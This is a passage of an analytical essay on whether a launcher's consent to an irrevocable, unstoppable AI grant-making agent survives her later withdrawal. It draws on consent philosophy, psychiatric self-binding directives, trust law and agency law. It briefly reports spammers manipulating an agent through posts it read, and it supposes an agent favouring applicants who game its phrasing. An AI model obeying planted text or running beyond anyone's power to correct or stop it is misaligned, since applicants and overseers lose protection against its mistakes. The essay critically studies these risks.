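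The argument for making such an agent irrevocable is that every ordinary will depends on the people who carry it out. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts. Brod refused, which is why people can read *The Trial* today. Hu and Long observe that a faithful agent would have burned them. They call trust the "safety valve" of ordinary wills, because executors and courts could adapt a dead person's instructions to circumstances she had not foreseen.

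The project's design does allow the agent to end, but only through a procedure that its author accepted in the will, such as a joint decision by her descendants or a certificate from a court. If she chose the court, the agent would be less sovereign than the project's description suggests.

Permanence is also expensive. Under their design, the agent may spend only the returns on its money. At a return of 4 percent a year, the grant-making agent would need $300,000 to cover its running costs of $12,000 a year, before it gave anything away.

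### Fixed code and unpredictable judgment

Schelling's argument works best when the other side knows what the commitment will lead to. A buyer who reads the cupcake machine's code knows that one ether will still buy one cupcake next year. An applicant who reads the grant-making agent's code learns only that a language model will read his application, not what the model will decide.

According to Hu and colleagues, the central dilemma is that people put such agents on infrastructure that nobody can tamper with because they don't want to trust its operators, but then they have to trust a model that makes things up and that outsiders can manipulate. The spammers who convinced the Spore.fun agent that it owned Betty's token didn't need to break into its enclave, because they could use posts it was supposed to read. An enclave can prove which program ran, but not that the program made a sensible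 decision. Qu and colleagues add that an agent tends to build on its own earlier outputs, so a small early mistake can grow over a long task.

An applicant could instead look at the agent's record. Several of Hu and colleagues' participants hoped people could use public ratings to decide which agents to trust, and the ERC-8004 standard now provides shared blockchain registries for agents' identities and feedback about them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined these registries on three blockchains and found that most registered identities never became active agents. After the researchers removed feedback they did not count as valid, none remained for 15.8 percent of the rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9 percent on BSC and 86.8 percent on Base. For now, a rating in these registries is often no help to an applicant.

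This changes the calculation for the playground. Let *a* be the probability that the agent, left alone, recognizes finished work and pays for it. Let *b* be the same probability when the launcher can step in to correct its mistakes. The applicant does better with the irrevocable agent only if

*a* > *b* × (1 − *q*).

Suppose the agent alone pays correctly 80 percent of the time, the launcher's corrections would raise this to 95 percent, and there is a 10 percent chance that she would take the money back. The right-hand side is then 85.5 percent, so the applicant is better off with the launcher in charge. He expects to gain $1,920 from an agent she can stop and $1,700 from one she cannot. If he thought there was a 30 percent chance that she would take the money, he would prefer the irrevocable agent. His preference depends on whether he has more to fear from the launcher or from the model,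 but an irrevocable launch locks in the choice for years, even if the model's judgment gets worse.

Applicants have good reason to want protection against a launcher who needs her money back in month 30. But if she wanted to stop the agent because it had begun to favor people who know which phrases it rewards, most honest applicants would be glad. Destroying all her controls prevents her from taking the money back, but it also prevents her from correcting the agent.

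## Why can consent normally be withdrawn?

In month 30, the person who launched the grant-making agent announces that she no longer agrees to what it does. Such an announcement is usually enough to withdraw consent. A hairdresser must stop cutting when the customer says stop, even if the customer asked for the haircut ten minutes earlier. If the reasons for this rule also apply to a launch, she validly withdrew her consent when she spoke, whatever the agent does next. Otherwise, her consent may still stand.

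### Alfred's ear and Bethany's lawn

In *Fickle consent*, Dougherty (2013) asks why a person's latest word should count for more than an earlier one. In the first of his two opening cases, Alfred has long wanted an earring and arranges for a friend to pierce his ear, but on the morning of the appointment he loses his nerve and calls it off. The friend knows that Alfred always does this and always regrets it. In the second, Bethany tells someone that he may take a shortcut across her lawn, then withdraws her permission because she wrongly believes he took her garden gnome. He can prove who really took it, so he knows she will later say that it would have been fine for him to cross.

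Piercing the ear or crossing the lawn would still be wrong. Dougherty is puzzled by this because promises work differently. If Alfred promises to help a friend move house, he can't get out of it by announcing that he takes the promise back. People could have treated consent the same way, making permission permanent once given.

Dougherty thinks the obvious explanation, that people should have autonomy over their own bodies and property, assumes what it is supposed to explain. If the friend relied on last week's permission to pierce Alfred's ear, he would still be following Alfred's decision about his own ear. Nobody thinks Alfred loses his autonomy when he carries out a plan he made last year.

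Another explanation is that each stage of a person's life has authority only over itself. Last week's Alfred then couldn't consent for today's Alfred, just as he couldn't consent for Bethany. But people are allowed to get a tattoo they will later regret, even though their later selves never agreed to it. And a person can't put somebody else under an obligation by promising, so if Alfred's later self counted as somebody else for this purpose, none of Alfred's promises would bind him.

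Dougherty argues that people can withdraw even unconditional consent. If Alfred had said outright that his permission was unconditional and then changed his mind, his friend would still have to put the needle away. So, on this view, consent isn't revocable merely because it carries an unspoken condition that the person doesn't change her mind. A defender of the launch might say that the launcher's consent is final because, by keeping no controls, she made it about as unconditional as she could. If Dougherty is right, calling her consent unconditional does not make it irrevocable.

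### Two rules for consent

Because he finds no feature of the individual act that explains why people can revoke consent, Dougherty compares two rules and asks which would serve people's interests better:

- PRESENT DISSENT: outside binding contracts, others must respect a person's well-formed dissent now, even if she gave well-formed consent in the past.
- INITIAL CONSENT: a person's well-formed initial consent overrides any dissent now.

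Consent or dissent is well-formed if the person is in a suitable state of mind when she gives it. Other considerations can outweigh the duty in the first rule, so someone fleeing a violent mob may cross Bethany's lawn even if she objects. Philosophers disagree about whether consent is a state of mind or something a person communicates, but this doesn't matter here because the launcher has both changed her mind and said so.

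INITIAL CONSENT has advantages. Alfred would get his earring, and the friend could plan the day around the appointment. PRESENT DISSENT lets people act on what they learn. New evidence usually improves people's beliefs, although it made Bethany's worse. People also often come to see their earlier values as immature.

Dougherty concedes that the two rules differ less than they seem to. Under INITIAL CONSENT, Bethany could irrevocably permit someone to cross her lawn on Tuesday on condition that she still wants him to then, which would protect her about as well as a permission she could revoke. Under PRESENT DISSENT, Alfred could promise not to back out of having his ear pierced, and promise to mow his enemy's lawn for a year if he did. He could still refuse at the last moment, and although he would be breaking his word, nobody would be entitled to pierce his ear.

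A launcher could attach a similar condition by having the agent stop whenever it receives a signed message from her. This would amount to an off switch, which the launcher of the grant-making agent didn't include. Conditional consent helps only people who think of the condition at the start.

People will sometimes use either rule badly. Under PRESENT DISSENT, a patient might get cold feet and miss an operation that she needs. Under INITIAL CONSENT, people would sometimes give unconditional permission that they shouldn't have given. Dougherty imagines Antonio, who is deeply in love and tells his boyfriend that he may enter his home whenever he likes. The two later become bitter enemies, and under INITIAL CONSENT Antonio could not take the permission back. In symbols, which are not Dougherty's, PRESENT DISSENT does better on this score if

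*p* × *H* > *w* × *B*.

Here *p* is the chance that someone gives unconditional consent unwisely under INITIAL CONSENT, and *H* is the harm she suffers because she can't withdraw it. *w* is the chance that someone withdraws consent unwisely under PRESENT DISSENT, and *B* is the benefit she misses. Alfred's *w* is close to 1, but his *B* is only an earring. Antonio's *H* includes an enemy having a permanent right to enter his home.

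Dougherty suspects that the left side is usually larger, but he admits this is hard to judge without empirical evidence. In a world that followed INITIAL CONSENT, people might become very good at adding conditions. He therefore also considers how easily other people could be mistaken about whether they had someone's consent.

His example is Maria, who invites Daniel home for sex after several drinks. She means the invitation to lapse if she changes her mind, but her wording doesn't make this entirely clear. At her apartment she says no. Under INITIAL CONSENT, whether Daniel believed he had her consent could depend on how he remembered a sentence from the bar. If he went ahead by force, he could tell a court that he had reasonably understood the invitation as unconditional. Under PRESENT DISSENT, he would have no such excuse, because she refused at the apartment. Someone in the same room can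 ask what the other person wants now, and that person is the best authority on it.

Dougherty also considers a rule that weighs everything a person has said for and against, past and present. He rejects it because nobody could reliably work out the balance.

The same two considerations explain why he makes an exception for contracts. A contract makes it easy to check what someone agreed to. Making consent binding is also more valuable when one party relies heavily on it and the other loses little by being unable to withdraw it. This is why a landlord usually can't evict a tenant just because he has changed his mind. People are much less willing to accept contracts that commit someone's own person far in advance, such as indentured servitude.

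### Jessica on the cliff

Sun (2025), in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, defends a firmer conclusion about a narrower range of cases. She begins with a 2013 video in which a woman, Jessica, stands attached to a rope at the edge of a canyon, facing a fall of about a hundred meters. Her boyfriend, Clayton, keeps counting down from five, but she can't bring herself to jump and says she no longer wants to. She repeatedly tells him not to push her, and he assures her that he won't, but then he pushes her and laughs.

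Viewers were furious with him. But Jessica later said in an interview that she had asked him that day to push her if she couldn't jump, and that she was glad he did. She had foreseen that she might change her mind and had tried to give consent that would still apply if she did.

Sun argues that Clayton wronged Jessica anyway. Sun doubts that irrevocable consent can be sufficiently informed, and she also appeals to bodily integrity, which she defines, following the legal scholars Jonathan Herring and Jesse Wall, as the point where a person's subjective experience meets the rest of the world. Autonomy gives priority to what a person values when she is calm, whereas bodily integrity concerns what she experiences in her body at a given moment. Fear may have taken away much of Jessica's autonomy on the cliff, but she still experienced a threat to her body. Sun believes that the power to consent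 exists partly to protect people from such threats, and that Jessica, when calm a few hours earlier, had no authority to deprive her later, frightened self of that protection.

The same reasoning applies to some medical decisions. Suppose a woman signs a directive refusing life-saving treatment, later develops dementia, and then wants the treatment. Sun thinks it would be wrong to let her die because of what she signed.

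Some of Sun's evidence comes from how people feel when they override a plea. In her example, a woman tells her family to commit her to a hospital if she ever becomes suicidal, even against her will, but when that happens, she begs them not to. Sun accepts that the family may be right to commit her, but thinks the awful feeling they are left with is a kind of guilt, which is appropriate because they acted without her consent. This is only modest evidence, since people also feel guilty when they have wronged nobody, and the family would presumably feel terrible just from watching her suffer.

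Sun acknowledges that her view seems to stop people from asking for help with things they want to do but can't make themselves do. She answers in part that Jessica really wanted to jump, which is different from being pushed. That seems right about Jessica, but it would be less persuasive to someone who wants a friend to hide their cigarettes.

### The nobleman and his wife

Sun explains what it means to bypass one's later self with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A young nobleman with socialist ideals expects to receive a large inheritance later in life and to become more conservative. He signs a document that will give the inheritance to the peasants, makes his wife the only person who can revoke it, and has her promise never to do so. In middle age he asks her to revoke it.

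Parfit suggests that the wife may reasonably see herself as committed to two people, the young man who asked for the promise and the husband who now wants her to break it. Sun infers that the young man lacked full authority to bind his older self, because otherwise the older man's request would not have put his wife in a dilemma.

The nobleman resembles the launcher more than Jessica does, since his case involves money, a change of mind years later, and an arrangement designed to survive that change. His case also raises a doubt about Sun's decision to limit her thesis to the body, because it threatens nobody's body. If the older nobleman's request carries some weight, the launcher's announcement about her $120,000 should carry some too, though the case doesn't show that either of them should get the money back. The nobleman also gave his wife the power to revoke the document, so she can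 at least weigh his two requests, whereas the launcher gave nobody that power over her agent.

### Does it matter if the person is afraid?

PRESENT DISSENT protects only well-formed dissent. Dougherty imagines a patient who agrees to surgery without anesthetic and then, overcome by pain and fear, asks the surgeon to stop. He finds it plausible that the surgeon is permitted to continue. Sun would call this a violation. She compares it to the case of a person who agrees to sex knowing that she will be afraid, and then is too afraid to continue. If her partner goes ahead, he commits rape, and her terror makes it worse.

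Sun concludes that consent should be hard to give and easy to withdraw, because acting on consent that isn't there may be a serious wrong, and holding back unnecessarily is not comparably bad. This reasoning works well for sex and for the canyon. The surgeon is a harder case, because a patient with a half-finished operation could be worse off than if the surgeon had finished or never begun.

Sun and Dougherty do disagree, but less than Sun suggests. She says he thinks fear and pain undermine a withdrawal because they are temporary changes of preference with an "alien cause". He uses that phrase about a different example, which he credits to the philosopher Andy Egan. In Homer's story, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast so that the Sirens' song can't lure him away. Egan imagines "Subtle Sirens", whose song leaves Odysseus calm and rational but makes him want to stay and listen. Dougherty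 thinks the sailors should untie him if he asks, so he doesn't think an outside cause is enough to cancel a withdrawal. A conference audience voted 27 to 10 against his view, and he leaves open exactly what counts as well-formed dissent.

The launcher could change her mind calmly, rather than out of fear, because the agent is biased or because she needs money. Her state of mind would therefore probably not stop either philosopher from counting her dissent.

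### Withdrawal in the law

In 1947, at the end of a trial of Nazi doctors, American judges set out ten principles for experiments on human beings, known as *The Nuremberg Code*. The first requires voluntary consent. The ninth allows the subject to end the experiment if he reaches a physical or mental state in which continuing seems impossible to him. This right is limited, since it doesn't obviously cover a subject who is merely bored or would rather do something else. But it protects people in severe distress, whose dissent Dougherty might regard as ill-formed. The tenth requires the scientist in charge to be prepared to stop at any stage if continuing is likely to injure, disable or kill the subject. The scientist therefore needs the power to stop the experiment even if the subject never asks.

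Under European law, the right to leave a clinical trial no longer depends on the participant's condition. *Protection of Subjects and Informed Consent*, a chapter of the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, allows participants to leave at any time, without giving a reason and without detriment. Leaving doesn't affect what researchers have already done, or the use of data they obtained while the consent was in force.

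The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, follows the same pattern. Article 7(3) gives people the right to withdraw consent to the processing of their personal data at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting was. Processing that was lawful before the withdrawal remains lawful, but the organization must then stop the processing concerned, according to *Consent under GDPR* (2026), a short guide from the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of Europe's data protection regulators.

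Sun reaches a similar position in ethics. She thinks that an attempt to give irrevocable consent does give consent, but only until the person revokes it. On this view, the launcher of the grant-making agent couldn't complain about the grants it paid in its first 29 months merely because she later changed her mind, but new grants from month 30 on would lack her consent.

The right to withdraw consent under Article 7(3) of the GDPR applies only where consent is the legal basis for the processing, according to *Your right to withdraw your consent (Article 7(3))*, a guide from the Austrian privacy group noyb. The GDPR has five other bases. For example, a shop may use a customer's address to deliver her order because of their contract, so she has given no consent to withdraw. If a company relies instead on its own legitimate interests, she can object to the processing under a separate right.

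Blockchains make withdrawal difficult because data stored on them usually stay there. In its July guidelines on the technology, the EDPB (2026) does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse. If an organization stores personal data on the basis of consent and the person withdraws that consent, the organization must delete or anonymize the data. It could make this possible by keeping the data elsewhere and putting only a coded fingerprint of them on the blockchain. Once it erases the original data and the secret used to make the fingerprint, nobody should be able to link the fingerprint to a person.

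Some blockchains offer no way to delete personal data about the parties to a transaction. The European Data Protection Board recommends that organizations not rely on consent for processing that requires transactions on these blockchains. It treats permanence as a reason why consent can't justify the processing, rather than as something people agree to by using a permanent record. It adds that consent can't restrict people's rights over their data. An organization may still have another legal basis, but it has to show that the basis applies.

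Privacy law's reasoning about withdrawing consent may not apply to launches. The law protects people from organizations that hold their data and are often more powerful than they are, whereas the launcher set up the arrangement herself and nobody pressed her to give up the controls. If the reasoning did apply, a defender of an unstoppable agent would need something other than the launcher's consent to justify what the agent does after she withdraws it.

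### How much of this applies to a launch?

Sun's thesis barely applies to the grant-making agent, because she limits it to consent about the body and to cases in which acting without consent would be a serious wrong, and she accepts that a gift of property can be irrevocable. But her argument would apply to other launches. If someone put an unstoppable agent in charge of their own insulin pump and later told it to stop, Sun would have to say that the agent no longer had their consent, however firmly they had earlier ruled out changing their mind.

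Dougherty's reasons apply more widely, since Bethany's lawn is property. People who launch agents also get new evidence, revise their values and make mistakes, and they have much more time to do so than someone who gives permission to cross a lawn on Tuesday. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each month there is an independent 1 percent chance that the launcher will acquire a good reason to withdraw. The chance that she will have acquired one is about 26 percent by month 30 and 70 percent by month 120.

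His point about mistaken beliefs, which he relied on to settle the comparison between the rules, applies less well to the launch of an agent. It is strongest when people are in the same room. If the blockchain has a record of what the launcher did on the first day, nobody has to remember it. Her change of mind is harder to check, because an impostor could announce it in her name. In this respect the launch looks more like a written contract than like Maria's invitation. She could make her change of mind easier to check by signing the announcement with the private key to the address from which she funded the agent. If she still has that key and nobody has stolen it, her dissent would be about as easy to verify as her original transfer.

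Dougherty's reasons for making an exception for contracts cover only part of what the agent does, so treating the launch as a contract would not fully defend it. An applicant who has spent $1,500 repairing a playground has relied on the agent's offer and has a strong claim to his $4,000. People who might apply in year eight have not relied on anything yet, while the launcher has a lot to lose if she can't recover the unspent money. This suggests holding her to offers that people have already acted on and letting her withdraw from the rest, unless a gift, a trust or some other binding arrangement commits her to more.

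None of this shows that consent must always be revocable. Dougherty points out that even if PRESENT DISSENT is the most useful rule, it takes a wider moral theory to explain why people must follow useful rules. One such theory is rule-consequentialism, which holds that people should follow the rules that would have the best results. Someone could accept Dougherty's verdict about ears and lawns and still argue that INITIAL CONSENT works better for launches, because strangers will trust an agent whose launcher can't interfere. They would have to show that this extra trust is worth ten years of exposure to the launcher's mistakes, and that the launcher couldn't have earned most of it by giving up only the power to take back money she had already offered.

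These arguments also don't show that people can consent only to things they can stop. If Jessica had jumped on her own, she could not have stopped halfway down, but it would be odd to say that she had never consented to the fall. A patient under general anesthetic can't withdraw consent either. But the fall is over in seconds, and nobody makes any decisions during it. The surgeon makes decisions but can stop if something goes wrong. The grant-making agent may go on making decisions for years, and its launcher has arranged things so that nobody can stop it.

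## When may people bind themselves for good?

A parent who puts money into an irrevocable trust for her children can't take it back if she changes her mind, and most people think that is fair. If she signed a contract to become someone's slave, no court would enforce it. The person who launched the grant-making agent gave up some money and all control over how the agent spends it. Whether her consent still binds her in month 30 depends partly on whether the launch is more like the trust or the slavery contract.

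### Selling oneself into slavery

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill explains in *On Liberty* (1859) why the law is right to treat a contract to become a slave as void. He has to explain this because the book argues that society should not interfere with choices that affect only the person who makes them. He bases that rule on respect for the person's liberty, and adds that a voluntary choice is evidence that she finds what she chose desirable, or at least bearable.

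Selling oneself into slavery undermines both reasons. The seller uses his liberty once and gives up all later use of it, which defeats the purpose of letting him decide about his own life. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom can't require that a person be "free not to be free". After the sale, his staying is also no longer evidence that the position suits him. If a servant who could leave stays for ten years, other people can presume that the position suits him well enough, but a slave would still be there even if he hated it.

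Gerald Dworkin, a later philosopher quoted by Andrew Sneddon, bases the ban on the need to preserve a person's liberty to make future choices. Applied strictly, this would rule out far too much, since even a two-year lease takes away some future choices. Mill acknowledged that ordinary life continually requires people to accept limits on their freedom, and wrote that perhaps only contracts about money or its equivalent should leave someone no freedom at all to withdraw.

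Mill also discusses Wilhelm von Humboldt, a Prussian thinker who wanted the law to limit the duration of every promise of personal service and to let either spouse end a marriage by declaring it over. Mill found this too simple, because a man who has encouraged someone to build part of her life around his promise has new obligations to her and to any children they have had. Mill thought these obligations should barely affect the man's legal freedom to leave but greatly affect whether he may morally do so.

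By Mill's standard, the launch looks fairly harmless. The launcher gave up $120,000, and she can still live, work and marry as she likes. But his point about evidence applies to her. If she could stop the agent and didn't, each month it ran would be some evidence that she still approved. Because she can't stop it, it would be running in month 30 whether she approved or not, so the only evidence of her approval is her decision to launch it.

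In *Reformulating Mill's Harm Principle*, Saunders notes that the ban on slavery contracts does not appear to fit Mill's principle. He suggests that Mill should have allowed interference only to prevent harm that the victim has not consented to. This doesn't settle the case of a slave who agreed to the sale at the time but objects now, because one would still have to know whether the earlier consent or the present objection counts.

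In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that preventing people from harming themselves justifies a criminal prohibition only when their choice is less than substantially voluntary, for instance because someone coerced them or they didn't know the facts (Richard Arneson, *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, 2005). A fully voluntary sale into slavery would then be the seller's own business. But Feinberg doubted that courts could tell which sales were fully voluntary, and a mistake would condemn someone to slavery for life. The state could therefore presume that no such sale was fully voluntary and refuse to enforce any. He also held that the more serious and permanent the harm a choice risks, the more voluntary the choice has to be.

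Mill objects to a person giving up future choice however clear-headed she was, but his objection is strongest when she gives up control over something like her whole life. Feinberg doesn't object in principle, but he demands better proof that she meant and understood the commitment. Mill would probably let the launcher's decision about her money stand. Feinberg would first ask how much she knew about what the agent might do over ten years.

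### Ulysses contracts

Some psychiatric patients want to give up a future choice, and a few legal systems help them do so. In a Ulysses contract, or self-binding directive, someone with a mental illness agrees in advance to compulsory treatment during a crisis, even if she refuses it at the time. (Ulysses is the Latin name of Odysseus, whose sailors tied him to the mast.) These directives suit episodic illnesses such as bipolar disorder. The German study *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that a member of the treatment team also signs the directive, and that the patient can't revoke it in the circumstances for which she wrote it.

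The Netherlands has had a law on these directives since 2008 and revised it in 2020. Under the revised act, as published by Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's official publication service, the patient and the clinician responsible for her care write down when she should receive compulsory care, what it may include, how long it may last and when it must end. They also set a date on which the directive itself expires. An independent doctor or another approved expert certifies whether she can judge her own interests. She can change or withdraw the directive later only by going through the same steps, and someone would presumably not get the certificate during a psychosis.

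If a crisis comes, a judge decides whether to hold her to what she wrote. First, an independent psychiatrist who has not treated her for at least a year reports on her condition, and a public prosecutor applies to the court. The judge hears the patient unless she cannot or will not speak, and should rule within three working days. According to *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* (Nauta and Meynen, 2025), the judge must find that she has a mental disorder, that it creates a risk of harm, and that compulsory care is a necessary, effective and proportionate response. A first authorization lasts at most six months.

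A large British survey suggests that many patients support self-binding directives. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analyzed an online questionnaire that the charity Bipolar UK sent to the 20,134 people on its mailing list in 2017. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder in the sample, 719 (77 percent) thought a self-binding statement was a good idea, 120 were ambivalent and 90 were against it. The researchers sorted the written reasons of 565 respondents into themes. Of the 463 in this group who supported directives, 89 percent mentioned that illness distorts their thinking.

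About half of the 65 opponents had practical worries, for example that a plan would go out of date, and 40 percent thought that their judgment when unwell could still be valid. One wrote that even when mad, "I'm still a human and have the right to make decisions". Sun, who thinks that a frightened person's refusal still counts, would probably agree.

The survey may overstate support. Only 5.6 percent of the people on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, and the question began with the claim that some people think such a statement is a good idea.

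Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed seven patients who had a directive, 13 professionals and one policy expert, all with direct experience of the Dutch system. Most of the patients and professionals said that directives give patients more control over their care. The policy expert added that just having a directive had persuaded some patients to continue treatment voluntarily.

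They had less confidence in how the system worked, partly because it can be hard to tell when a crisis has begun. One patient's sister phoned the care team to warn that the patient was getting ill. The staff replied that they had seen the patient the day before and nothing was wrong, but within a few weeks it was clear that the sister was right. A nurse practitioner described a case in which everyone, including the court, agreed that treatment had to start at once, but the authorization did not come within three days.

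Van Melle and colleagues warn that people who wrote directives, or helped write them, are likely to approve of them. Ruhr University Bochum's *Psychiatric advance directives have more advantages than disadvantages* (2023) reports a more confident conclusion by researchers in Bochum, London, Berlin and Amsterdam that the benefits clearly outweigh the risks.

Even so, the usual justification for these directives doesn't apply to the launcher. The patients in the survey wanted doctors to overrule them because they expected to be unable to think clearly, but the launcher may be thinking clearly in month 30. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* raises a similar problem within psychiatry, since a patient may still be legally competent when someone enforces the contract. Patients can also draw on experience of earlier crises, whereas the launcher may never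 have run such an agent before. One of van Melle and colleagues' interviewees said that she learned more every time she got ill and could add it to her directive.

Dutch law also offers an answer to Mill because, as Nauta and Meynen emphasize, one permitted aim of compulsory care is to restore the patient's autonomy. She loses a choice now so that she can make more of her own choices later. An irrevocable launch doesn't restore any ability that the launcher had lost.

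### Gifts and trusts

A completed gift is the simplest choice that the law treats as final. Under English and American law, a gift is typically complete once the donor hands something over, intending to give it away, and the recipient accepts it. Until then the donor can usually change her mind, because a bare promise of a gift isn't legally binding. Afterwards she can't, unless something was wrong with the gift from the start, such as fraud or improper pressure. German law protects donors more, often letting them ask for a gift back if they become unable to support themselves within ten years of making it. This might help a launcher who had lost her job, if there were a recipient who could return the money.

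Making a gift irrevocable usually does little harm, because nothing is left to decide once the gift is complete. The donor knows on the day what she has given up, and the recipient can make plans without worrying that she will want it back.

In a trust, a person called the settlor transfers property to a trustee, who must manage it for the beneficiaries on terms the settlor sets. If the trust is irrevocable, she keeps no right to change the terms or take the property back. The launcher could have put her $120,000 in such a trust, with instructions to fund neighborhood projects. Applicants would have had much the same protection against her changing her mind, and that protection was the best reason for giving up the off switch.

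The trustee has duties that the agent doesn't. He must follow the trust's terms, put the beneficiaries' interests before his own, take reasonable care and keep accounts. If beneficiaries think he has failed, they can sue. A court can order him to compensate for the loss, or it can replace him, and the trust continues under the new trustee.

A trust that its settlor can't revoke may still change. The general rule, according to i-law's legal commentary *Variation of Trusts Act 1958*, is that nobody can alter the terms without the beneficiaries' agreement. XXIV Old Buildings (2017), a set of London barristers, lists several ways to change an English trust. The document creating the trust may give someone the power to amend it. Under a rule from the 1841 case *Saunders v Vautier*, beneficiaries can agree to end the trust if they are all competent adults and together own the whole benefit. A court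 can also give the trustees extra powers where this is expedient. In a case described in Mondaq's *Courts will vary trustees' powers where it benefits the trust*, the High Court amended a trust deed because the trustees lacked a power they needed to manage the trust.

Some beneficiaries can't agree to change a trust because they are children or have not been born yet. Under the *Variation of Trusts Act 1958*, a court may approve new terms on their behalf. A High Court judge did so for four family settlements in 2015, in a judgment published by The National Archives. The settlor's wishes don't decide the matter. In *Goulding v James* (1996), the Court of Appeal approved new terms that plainly went against what the woman who made the will wanted. So although the settlor can't change an irrevocable trust, other people sometimes can.

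English courts mostly refuse to uphold a private trust that serves a purpose rather than particular beneficiaries, because nobody could hold the trustee to that purpose. A fund for neighborhood projects would probably have to qualify as a charity. Public officials could then enforce the trust, and a court or regulator could redirect the money if the original purpose became impossible or badly outdated. The grant-making agent resembles the private trusts that courts usually reject, because nobody can hold it to its purpose.

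### The dead hand

Even with a trustee and a court involved, the law has been reluctant to let people control property indefinitely. Wealthy English families once tried to tie up their estates so that no heir could ever sell them. Judges responded with the rule against perpetuities, which they developed from the *Duke of Norfolk's Case* of 1682. Under the classic rule, a future interest in property is valid only if it is certain either to become someone's or to fail within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the interest was created. A gift "to the first of my descendants to become a doctor" is invalid because the first doctor in the family might appear two hundred years later.

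The rule against perpetuities reflects a fear of control by the dead, often called the "dead hand". Someone who set up a trust and has since died can't learn that circumstances have changed, and the more she controls, the less freedom living people have to use the property as they think best. The rule gives her enough time to provide for people she knows and for their children until they grow up. Strictly speaking, it limits how long ownership may remain uncertain, not how long a trust may last.

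Some places have relaxed or abolished the rule against perpetuities, which limits how long a trust can tie up property. English law now allows 125 years for most new trusts, and some American states, including South Dakota, have abolished the rule. Charities can generally last forever, but this is less worrying because courts and regulators can update their purposes.

The grant-making agent will probably run out of money long before any of these limits. Its running costs alone are $1,000 a month. Its $120,000 would last 21 years only if its spending exceeded its income by no more than about $476 a month, and 125 years only if the difference were no more than $80. Only donations could keep it going that long, whereas the agents that Hu and Long imagine for the dead are meant to last indefinitely. But a living launcher who has locked herself out, like a dead settlor, can't update her instructions.

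### How the agent compares

When the law accepts a binding choice, the person gives up something limited, usually for a limited time or in a single completed act. Other people often rely on the choice, and an outside authority can step in if things go wrong.

| Arrangement | What the person gives up | For how long | Who relies on it | Who can step in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery contract (void) | Her liberty | Life | The buyer | Nobody, if the law enforced it |
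| Completed gift | One thing or sum | Permanently, in a single act | The recipient | A court, if the gift was flawed from the start |
| Dutch self-binding directive | Her veto over some treatment | Up to six months at first | The patient when well, and her family | A judge, before the court-authorized care begins |
| Irrevocable trust | The property in the trust | Often decades | The beneficiaries | A court, which can order or replace the trustee |
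| Grant-making agent | $120,000 and control over its use | Unknown | Donors, and applicants who have begun work | Perhaps a token issuer, by freezing the money |

The launcher's financial loss can't exceed $120,000 unless the agent also makes agreements that bind her. But she also gives up control over years of decisions about who gets the money, and she can't know in advance what those decisions will be. A donor who gives the same sum to a neighbor makes only one decision and knows who will get the money.

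The agent's lack of an end date counts against the launch, because the launcher could have written one into its code, much as a Dutch patient must include one in her directive.

Other people's reliance supports holding her only to offers that applicants have already acted on, and perhaps to the terms on which donors gave. The law of agency makes some powers irrevocable for a related reason, to protect someone other than the person who granted them. Mill did not think a reluctant party must always keep a promise at any cost to his own happiness, even when others had relied on it.

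The most serious difference is that no outside authority oversees the agent. A trust needs much more supervision than a completed gift, which leaves no decisions to make, because a trustee may make decisions for decades. The agent has about as many decisions left to make as a trustee but about as little supervision as a completed gift.

Courts supervise trustees to guard against mistakes as well as theft. A defender of the launch could reply that theft is the main concern, and that the agent has no motive to steal. Many of a trustee's duties do exist to prevent him from enriching himself, and in practice few people would go to court over a $120,000 fund. But trustees also owe a duty of care because even honest people make mistakes, as the agent does.

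Suppose a human trustee began to favor applicants who had learned which phrases he liked. Someone could complain, and a court could replace him or order him to stop, and the fund would go on making grants. If the agent did the same thing, a court couldn't replace it. An order to the launcher would achieve nothing because she couldn't comply. An order to the company that issues the agent's dollar tokens might work, but only by freezing the money, so honest applicants would get nothing either.

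If the launch was neither a valid gift nor a valid trust, English law would probably treat any money the agent has not yet spent as still belonging to the launcher. If the agent has made grants of $1,000 a month and received no donations, that would be $60,000 in month 30. A judge could declare that the $60,000 is hers, but the agent would go on spending it unless the token issuer helped.

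## Is the agent still acting with consent after the launcher says stop?

In month 30, the launcher of the grant-making agent publishes a signed statement that she no longer agrees to anything it does. The agent has $60,000 left. If it gives $1,000 a month in grants and receives no donations, the money will last another 30 months, and half of it will go to grants.

Whether the agent still acts with the launcher's consent is open to dispute. Her consent may still hold, because she meant it to be final. It may have ended, so that the agent now acts without anyone's permission. Or she may never have given continuing consent, and launching the agent was more like letting an animal out of a cage. Each answer raises difficulties for its defenders.

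### If her consent still holds

Answering yes best suits a defender of the launch, because it makes a funding grant in month 31 as legitimate as one in month 3. The agent signs funding agreements in the launcher's name, so the closest legal comparison is with someone who authorizes another person to act for her, and the law of agency has long dealt with people who regret giving that authority.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains the main American rules of agency. A Restatement summarizes judge-made law, and courts often follow it although it is not a statute. Under section 3.10, an agent's authority ends when the principal, the person the agent acts for, tells the agent that it is revoked. This applies "notwithstanding any agreement" between them, so even a signed promise never to revoke doesn't preserve the authority.

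Under English law too, a principal can revoke an agent's authority even if their contract calls it irrevocable, though she may then owe damages for breaking the contract. Sumption (2016) explained this rule when giving the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Bailey and another v Angove's PTY Limited*. Angove's, an Australian winemaker, used a British company called D&D to sell its wine to retailers and collect the price. D&D became insolvent while two retailers still owed money, and Angove's ended its authority to collect it. D&D's liquidators argued that the authority had to continue because D&D needed it to recover its commission, but the court rejected this argument.

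An agent can commit his principal as if she had agreed in person, and he owes her loyalty in return. Courts don't force people to stay in a relationship of that kind. If the launcher had promised her donors that she would leave the fund alone, she might owe them compensation for breaking that promise, but a human agent would still have to stop signing in her name.

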